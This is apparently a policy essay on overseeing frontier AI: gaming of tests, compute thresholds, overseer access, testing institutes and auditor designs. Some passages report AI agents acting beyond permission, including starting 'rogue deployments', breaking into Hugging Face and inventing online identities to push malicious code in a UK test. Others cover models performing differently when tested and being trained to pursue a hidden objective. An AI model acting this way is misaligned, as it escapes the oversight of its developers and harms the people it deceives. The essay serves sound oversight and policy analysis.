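These calculations assume that the test stays as accurate as it was when the overseer adopted it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in the summer of 2026, argue that it will not. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how others will assess them begin to aim for the measure rather than the goal behind it. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran during it. A monitoring scheme for AI becomes predictable in the same way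 to developers and to the models themselves, which may perform differently in tests than in ordinary use.

If a developer trains a model on a test or on tasks like it, the model can learn to beat the test without anyone having to study it and work out how. Gasser and colleagues think this makes the problem worse in AI, though they overstate how directly test results feed into training. A developer can also train on a test by accident. OpenAI disclosed that several standard tests had got into GPT-4's training data this way. An overseer can slow the process by keeping its questions secret, as the US government does with a classified cyber benchmark. Gasser and colleagues regard such measures as necessary but expect them only to delay the problem.

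They make the same objection to adaptive governance, which they think assumes that the instruments supplying the evidence remain reliable. This is a fair criticism of a scheme that only adjusts its thresholds. It applies less to the American air-quality programme, whose reviewers changed what they measured, switching from smoke to fine particles. The reviewers had decades to do so, though, and soot does not change in response to being monitored, as an AI model might.

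The main remedy is to evaluate the tests as regularly as the models. Reviewers would look for sudden saturation, bunched scores among the leading models, gains that do not appear in real use, and leaked questions. Each major test would have a sunset clause and expire unless someone showed that it still worked. Gasser and colleagues also want several evaluators with different incentives, and several measures that are not combined into a single score. They would rely less on fixed targets and more on agreed procedures for revising them. The US Food and Drug Administration already asks for something like this with AI-enabled medical devices, requiring companies to describe in advance what they will change and how they will check the result.

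Some of these remedies create new problems. If a test expires before its replacement is ready, any trigger that depends on it stops working, so the law should provide a default, such as closer inspection of every new model until then. Using several tests also produces more false alarms. If five independent tests each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, and one flag is enough to set off the trigger, about 41% of safe models will set it off. This strengthens the case for making inspection, rather than a ban, the automatic response. Gasser and colleagues don't specify which institutions should do the reviewing or how they would work.

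### Compute thresholds and company size

Training compute is the indicator that legislators have written into law. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, test them for flaws and protect their weights (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵, and laws in California, New York and Illinois now use 10²⁶.

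Compute had practical advantages. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that, among models of a given type, those trained with more compute are generally more capable. Officials can define and verify the amount fairly easily, and since the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold spares small firms. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the main reason for using a threshold is that it identifies potentially dangerous systems early and easily, though imperfectly.

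A fixed threshold eventually covers too many models. No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ operations when the US government chose that number. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's lower threshold and that the European Commission had not committed to using its power to update it.

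A fixed compute threshold also misses a growing number of capable models over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slowest of these rates, an ability that requires 10²⁶ operations today will require 10²⁵ in about two years, and at the fastest, the same drop will happen in less than seven months.

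Developers can also make a model below the compute threshold more capable without waiting. They can train a smaller existing model further, reuse parts of other models, expand a model they already have, or let a model compute for longer when it answers. Additional training typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari estimates that longer computation at the time of use might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶, and finds that existing thresholds don't count this computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that many such techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of computation, so a small model cannot always catch up.

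Defenders of compute thresholds reply that deliberate evasion is unlikely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lying to the government about it. This addresses concealment, but most ways to stay under the threshold are legal and don't require lying. In April 2025 the Institute for Law and AI still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-based thresholds, provided that officials could update the compute threshold quickly.

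Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ compute threshold. A spending threshold would have covered its developer whatever the model's size. Companies also change more slowly than models, and officials don't need technical training to read a budget.

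When counting operations, it is also unclear whether the total should include failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Nor is it clear whether a model should have the same legal status as an earlier model that produced its more efficient design. A company-based law does not have to settle these questions or decide when an altered model counts as new. It can require a developer to report regularly on any new abilities it has found, and it can cover dangers that do not belong to any single model, such as poor protection of trade secrets or a saboteur on the staff.

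A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience treating related firms as one. Research spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company can build, because a well-funded start-up may not reach California's revenue threshold until long after it has trained a dangerous model.

Maldonado would rather have federal experts define frontier models by their dangerous abilities and keep the definition up to date. That comes closer to the real concern, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that people still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. The two approaches can be combined, with company size determining who must test and report, and the test results determining which models need closer inspection. Neither approach would cover a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply, because the firm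 would have no duty to run the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, but they favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI if dangerous abilities spread that widely.

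## What overseers can see inside AI companies

An overseer's access limits how well it can measure a model. Outside testers usually get a few days to query a frontier model before its release, and they can read what the developer chooses to share. Whether that is enough depends on what they are looking for and whether they need to check the model or the company that runs it.

### Levels of access

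| Access | What it can reveal | What it misses | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The developer's own tests, results and decisions | Problems the developer did not look for or left out | The developer's, except where a law requires publication |
| Public interface | How the released product behaves | Abilities that filters hide; anything before release | Nobody's, beyond a customer's account |
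| Pre-release access | Dangerous abilities while there is still time to act | How the developer uses the model itself | The developer's, in the US and UK |
| Internal records and staff | How staff use models, what warnings they had and what they did | Whatever nobody recorded or mentions | Usually the developer's, though the European Commission can demand some records |
| Permanent presence | Everyday practice, and changes between tests | Work that goes on out of the inspectors' sight | The developer's, since no AI law yet requires it |

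*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways pre-release access varies: how far into a model testers can look, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, testers see only the model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model and lets testers retrain it. Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse requests, so that testers can learn what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

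Time is often the tightest limit on outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some assessments last more than 20 working days, which is long enough for testers to design tests for that model and rerun the ones that went wrong. But long assessments take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. Money is also a limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's finding that evaluations on a small computing budget can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

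Auditors tend to ask for deeper access to models, and companies tend to refuse it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much deeper access helps, using neural networks trained to act as auditors. The experiments varied how many of a model's internal layers the auditor could see, how many queries it could send and how large its own network was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to internal layers when the auditor had to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. In a third task, detecting lies by four large language models, the first internal layer gave most of the benefit, and seeing more layers did not always help with kinds of lie the auditor had not seen before.

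The first two experiments used very small models, and none of the three dealt with hacking or biology, so the results don't establish how many more queries or how much more computing power would make up for not seeing inside a frontier model. They do suggest that a developer unwilling to give an overseer access to its model's internals could bargain by offering more queries and computing power instead, unless the overseer has reason to suspect the developer of tampering with the answers.

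### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is hard to oversee because outsiders mostly get access to a model through its release, and a developer may never release a model it uses internally. The risk also depends on what the company lets the model do and who watches it, which a tester can't learn just by questioning the model. An outsider would have needed the logs to find the hidden message board that OpenAI's staff overlooked for weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this kind of access "outside-the-box" and describes it as highly limited at present. It also covers source code, training data and documents about how the organisation works.

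The most ambitious attempt so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise periodically rather than wait for model releases. It asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down, and it expected them to get better at this within months. Events supported this warning, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by July.

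The companies could not veto the public report, and METR calls this a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have silently withdrawn partway through, so readers cannot know whether a fifth one started and dropped out. Companies could also redact non-public information about themselves. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its judgement. It seldom challenged redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central.

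The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach had narrower terms. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. OpenAI had already taken the model out of use, which may partly explain these limits. Still, the investigators got less access to the model after a serious incident than METR had received before one. A company that fears blame will often want to limit investigators' access.

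### The American and British testing institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the centre's parent institute, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. The number of models tested may be smaller, because one model can go through several evaluations. Developers often provide versions with weakened or no safeguards, and staff from other agencies can take part, in classified settings if necessary.

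This is good access, but outsiders can see very little of what it produced. NIST says the agreements led to voluntary product improvements, but it gives no examples and doesn't say how long the tests lasted. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and a senator's office wrote to the White House to ask about it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models that summer described several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The American findings may be secret. However, Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the government's decision to block two Anthropic models in June, though the centre had apparently tested one of them days before.

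The British institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, and had tested more than 30 by December 2025. The UK government says the institute works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. That may help explain why some safeguards have become much harder to break, though developers had their own reasons to improve them.

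In late July 2026 the institute also looked at how agents behave during hacking tests. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The testers had connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so ordinary customers would probably see much less of this. But the agents reached real people from inside a government test, so an overseer with deep access needs its own secure laboratories.

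All of this British work depends on the developers' consent, but in September 2026 that consent was not enough. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had left the British testers out of its pre-release evaluations. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who said that this was policy "because they're American companies". The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing a model with partners, which is sensible if the delay is short.

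The administration reversed the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not promise that the arrangement would last, saying that a country that depends on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). In July he had defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would do little to give testers access to a model that an American company uses only in the United States.

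### Inspectors who stay

Government inspectors at US nuclear plants have access that does not depend on the company's goodwill. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors, usually at least two, at each operating plant. They have an office on the site, watch the control room, walk around the plant, check repairs and safety tests, and are the first officials on hand when something goes wrong. Federal rules give them the same unfettered access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation checks, and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. An inspector can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

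American bank regulators also keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners read internal reports, question managers and test how the bank measures its risks. Federal law entitles them to examine all of a national bank's affairs. Regulators rotate the lead examiner every few years, and senior examiners who resign must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

Because an AI developer has no control room to walk through, an inspector would need an account that can read the logs, the permissions of internal agents and the results of safety tests, as well as the right to talk to staff without a manager present. Having a desk in the office matters less, though people do mention things over lunch that they would not put in writing. Draft legislation in Congress has included the idea of placing evaluators inside developers. This would achieve little if the law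 guaranteed evaluators entry to the building but let the company decide on their account access.

Savings banks in the American South provide evidence that regular supervision changes what companies do. In September 1983 the regional office that supervised them in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, officially for better transport links. Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving, and only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. Those two had to cover nearly 500 savings banks across 550,000 square miles. Supervision did not return to normal for about two years, while the rules stayed the same as in the rest of the country.

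The effect of supervision is usually hard to measure because supervisors spend more time on riskier banks. In this case the supervisors left for reasons unrelated to the banks, so Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, could treat the move as a natural experiment. They compared how lending changed after the move at the district's federally chartered savings banks, of which there were about 170, with how it changed at similar banks elsewhere. Their main measure was the share of assets in risky property investments such as construction loans, which Congress had only recently allowed savings banks to make on a large scale.

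After the supervisors left, this share rose by roughly 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, and by the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. The district's banks also grew 15% to 21% faster. Without accounting devices, their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to other banks, at a time when the average savings bank reported a cushion of only about 3.5%. Their reported capital improved slightly because they made more use of these devices, so an overseer who relied on the banks' reports would have thought they were getting safer.

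The Texan oil boom seems unlikely to explain the result, which hardly changed when Kandrac and Schlusche left out Texas and also appeared when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states with little oil. Commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such shift. The economists attribute about 24 additional bank failures to the lapse, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. This estimate is rougher than their other figures because they extrapolated it from the pattern of failures in other districts.

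In early 1986, other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of inspections. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, officials made more than 500 criminal referrals, and extra risk stopped building up.

The supervisors in this case visited the banks rather than being based there permanently, so the study supports frequent inspection more than permanent presence. They could also demand corrections, which neither AI institute can do. Savings bank owners could gamble with government-insured deposits. AI developers have no such insurance, though they too would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe. The age of the evidence is less of a problem. As Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) notes, many people considered the savings banks' supervisor the least effective in the country, and losing it still made a large difference.

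### The risks of letting overseers in

Developers object to deeper access mainly because it could expose trade secrets. The fear is realistic, since a tester who sees next-word probabilities can work out details of a model's design, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries already use. Testers can analyse a model through an interface without receiving a copy of it, read documents in a room on the company's premises, and work from temporary accounts that record every file they open. Newer cryptographic tools could hide more, but they are still too slow and awkward for routine use on large models. These measures restrict what an overseer can take away without giving the developer a say over which questions the overseer asks.

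The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that an office able to see every developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. If the overseer tests models on the developers' own computers, spies cannot steal the weights from it, but they could still steal its findings, which might include a working attack on every new model. Security clearances and classified testing offer some protection, but they also keep the findings from the public and could turn the overseer into an arm of the intelligence agencies. A partial remedy is to classify the method of an attack and, once the developer has had time to fix the vulnerability, publish the fact that testers found an attack that worked.

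Inspectors who spend years among the same people may start to see things their way. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. The usual safeguards are rotation and a waiting period before an inspector can join the company. One drawback of rotation is that a new inspector does not know whom to ask. But the 250 outsiders sent in 1986 stopped the build-up of risk even though they knew little about the banks. Kandrac and Schlusche think the outsiders might have achieved even more with local knowledge, which is a reason to stagger the rotations.

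METR softened its report because it would need the four companies' permission to return, even though it had no staff permanently based at any of them. A legal right of entry would remove that reason to soften reports. Friendship or the prospect of a well-paid job could still influence inspectors, so an overseer with this right would still need to rotate them.

The shortage of skilled staff is the hardest of these problems to solve with a rule. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine high-risk industries and estimates, as a rough first approximation, that a public AI auditor in the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News. Transformer puts the American centre's 2026 funding nearer $15 million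 by counting half of a loan, and reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff.

Unstable leadership also makes it hard to hire. The American centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. Few people who could earn much more at a developer will join an office whose director may be gone within months. A bill in Congress would make the centre a safer place to build a career by fixing its duties and budget in law, and would raise its funding to $20 million. Because there are few frontier developers, a government that wanted enough inspectors could hire them. Ten at each of five companies would be 50 people. Stein and colleagues would reserve public staff for the most sensitive tests and leave simpler ones to private firms under public supervision. That would let a small staff cover more, provided the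 firms do not depend on the goodwill of the developers they test.

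## Who should do the testing, and who should pay

Testers who need a developer's goodwill have a reason to be lenient. A government can remove that reason by employing the testers itself, but it then has to find and keep them, and politicians can pressure them instead. Private firms can hire more easily, but the company under test usually pays them.

Stein and colleagues divide an audit into devising the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and a different body can do each part. In the nine industries they compared, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could badly harm outsiders, where the information was sensitive and where a few companies dominated the market. Frontier AI shares these features. But Stein and colleagues recorded what governments chose without measuring how well those choices worked.

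Most proposals for frontier AI follow one of four designs. One is the self-regulatory organisation, a private body, funded by an industry, that sets and enforces rules under a public agency's supervision. Another is the independent verification organisation, a private body that the government approves to check whether developers meet safety requirements. Several of these organisations would compete for developers' business.

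| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who can dismiss the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The agency, under a law | Its own staff | Taxpayers, or companies through compulsory fees | Political leaders |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation, subject to a public agency's approval | Its own staff | All its member companies | Its board, but no single company |
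| Independent verification organisations | The government sets the goals and the verifier chooses the methods | The verifier | The developer that hires it | The developer, by switching; the government, by withdrawing approval |
| Hired auditors | The developers or the auditing profession | The auditor | The developer | The developer |

Who controls the payment for a test matters more than whose money it is. American nuclear plants pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, but a plant cannot withhold its fee or switch to a more lenient regulator.

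### A government agency that borrows the company's engineers

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Such an agency would not depend on developers for its income, but it might still depend on them for testing, just as the FAA has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of the work of certifying aircraft. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that bringing all of that work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

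Under rules that the FAA adopted in 2005, Boeing chose and supervised the engineers who certified its aircraft on the government's behalf. Before that, such engineers had answered more directly to the FAA. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn did not find out. The FAA had also delegated much of the software's safety assessment to Boeing. False sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people.

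The Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, cited in the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, 39% of them perceived undue pressure.

Delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing withheld information that would have mattered to any assessor, and the committee also found cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Flying had become much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff. Congress kept the arrangement in its 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve the individuals Boeing chose and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with them.

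An AI agency with too few staff would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because developers have most of the expertise and computing power. It could safely let them run routine tests whose results it can check. It should run tests of new or unfamiliar abilities itself, and require developers to report any change they make after an assessment. Such a change made the 737 MAX's software dangerous, and developers alter models far more often than Boeing alters aircraft.

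A public agency is also vulnerable to whichever government is in power. EPA's science advisers lost their seats within days of a change of administration, and the American AI testing centre lost two directors in a few months. Many people who want mandatory testing have therefore looked for a design that is more independent of both politicians and developers.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published the most influential of these designs in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a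 majority.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. The developer would share the model for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. Where national security was involved, they would work with federal agencies and national laboratories. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter. At first they would consult developers about the tests, but later they would write their own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them.

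Developers would take part voluntarily until the assessments had proved "effective and robust". After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. Models below the frontier would be exempt, which would protect start-ups and universities. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

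The case for industry funding is practical. Testing the largest models takes expensive computing power and people who could earn far more at a developer. An organisation outside government can pay such people more easily, and it can replace an obsolete test without waiting for a legislature. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists support from Microsoft's Satya Nadella and friendly comments from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred the idea to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA.

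FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and over 600,000 people who work for them. A firm that trades securities with the public generally has to join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sets qualifying examinations, inspects firms' records, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. Most of its income comes from members' fees. The SEC must approve most changes to its rules and can overturn its penalties, and members can then appeal to a federal court.

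In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA, a private regulator, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private organisation may not exercise government power without supervision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the American market would probably need a public agency able to review its decisions quickly.

FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has complained that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted". A consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits found that FINRA labelled none in the first year, though at least 13 seemed to qualify. These complaints are serious, but they do not show that a government agency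 would have done better. The SEC, which is a government agency, missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for years despite repeated warnings.

The comparison with FINRA is weakest on the number of members. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, so it can offend almost any one of them without endangering its budget. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget, and during the voluntary stage any of them could leave. A law could fix this by making the fees compulsory and setting the amount for several years at a time.

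Such a law would probably be necessary anyway. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a self-regulatory organisation for futures traders, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises one for the power grid, so Kahn's claim that only the SEC has explicit authority to supervise such organisations is too strong. But Congress gave each of these agencies authority over a particular industry, and it would have to do the same for AI to make developers join a similar body.

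Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary system but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, as Kahn reports. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the assessments work well enough to become mandatory. If the board decided, developers could postpone mandatory testing by disputing the quality of the tests. This would be harder if the law set a date for mandatory testing and officials could move it only by publishing their reasons. Bengio also wants independent auditors to check whether companies meet the body's standards. Hassabis describes a review before release, which might never cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

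### Five questions and a division of labour

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a body like FINRA could work, but they raise five questions about its design.

- How can it stay independent of the companies that fund it? Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but critics worry that the public members acquire conflicts of interest over time.
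- How should it handle findings that are themselves dangerous? No inspection of a brokerage has ever produced a national-security secret, while tests of frontier models will.
- Why should anyone else trust it? Allied governments may not accept standards from an American body with industry funding, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- What guarantees its access to models, and where will it find staff? Developers currently grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.
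- Can it measure what it needs to measure? Tests become too easy, results carry uncertainty that testers do not report, and a certificate describes a model that may soon change.

They mainly recommend keeping safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation structurally and financially separate from the start. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what counts as "safe" and "tested". Industry money would fund shared testing tools for all evaluators. An engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, could build these tools.

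Hassabis would put most of these functions in one organisation. Separating them would stop developers from using their fees to weaken the definition of a dangerous model, and it would save each evaluator from building its own tools. But a tester who discovered a new danger would have to wait for another body to add it to the specifications. Letting testers adopt temporary standards, which that body must confirm or reject within a few months, would avoid most of the delay.

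Neutral funding is also scarce. A legislature can cut a public grant, and the foundations that pay for much AI safety research have their own views about the risks. Developers could also gain some influence through the tools, because evaluators will run the tests that the tools make easy. But this is less worrying than a company influencing the pass mark, because outsiders can inspect the software.

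### Verifiers that compete for customers

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposes an industry of private regulators. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. The government would set required results, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire and pay one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and less intrusive methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that fall short.

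This would let officials who cannot design a good test of a frontier model rely on people who can. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* makes a related case for private verifiers under federal oversight, comparing them to financial auditors. The law requires public companies to publish their finances, and investors trust the figures because private auditors check them. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety policies they publish, but nobody is responsible for checking that they do. Within a day of OpenAI releasing a new coding model in February 2026, a campaign group accused the company of breaking its policy, and there was no trusted body to settle the dispute.

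The essay proposes that verifiers first check whether developers keep their promises, which requires no agreement on the ideal safeguards. Insurers could demand verification as a condition of cover, so it might begin without a new law. Several American bills would also rely on independent verifiers. The author, who has a small stake in an AI insurance start-up and advises two organisations in the field, acknowledges that verifiers could become too close to the industry, and that verification could cost more than new companies can afford or become a box-checking exercise.

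Competition can make the first of these problems worse. A verifier can attract customers by testing more cleverly, but also by passing more of them. Credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, often attracted customers with lenient ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when borrowers began to pay instead. A bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages as a security could then approach several agencies and choose the one that offered the best rating.

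According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, Moody's earned $199 million from rating such complex products in 2000 and $887 million in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Some of this was honest error, since the agencies' models drew on little data from periods when house prices fell nationwide, but the agencies had little commercial reason to look for the error.

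Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied how corporate ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch had a larger market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less accurately. The study covers company debt rather than mortgage securities, so bad models of the housing market cannot explain the result.

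Clark and Hadfield expect the government to prevent this by watching results. That works when failures are common enough to count. For example, a city could compare the accident rates of driverless cars under two private regulators and withdraw the licence of the worse one. But a strict and a lenient verifier of frontier models might both have perfect records for years, and the government might learn which was better only after a model that the lenient one had passed caused a disaster.

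A government can do better by testing the verifiers directly. Its laboratory could give them a model with a planted flaw and see who finds it. Anthropic researchers tried a version of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data. The exercise therefore measured access as well as skill, so a government using such tests would have to give every verifier the same access.

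How verifiers are paid also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market mathematically and finds that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire. Companies learn how hard the regulators are looking and behave just well enough, so the regulators earn little from inventing better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators regularly and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. This again requires someone else to repeat some of their work.

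### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make private auditors honest comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. The factory chose the auditor, paid the fee and passed the report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

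The sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for the new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. The new system changed several things together:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a bad report could not cost them their pay.
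3. Technical staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements. The auditors knew that this would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where an auditor would put them if the aim was to pass the factory without attracting attention.

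Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories they were assigned to than at those that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

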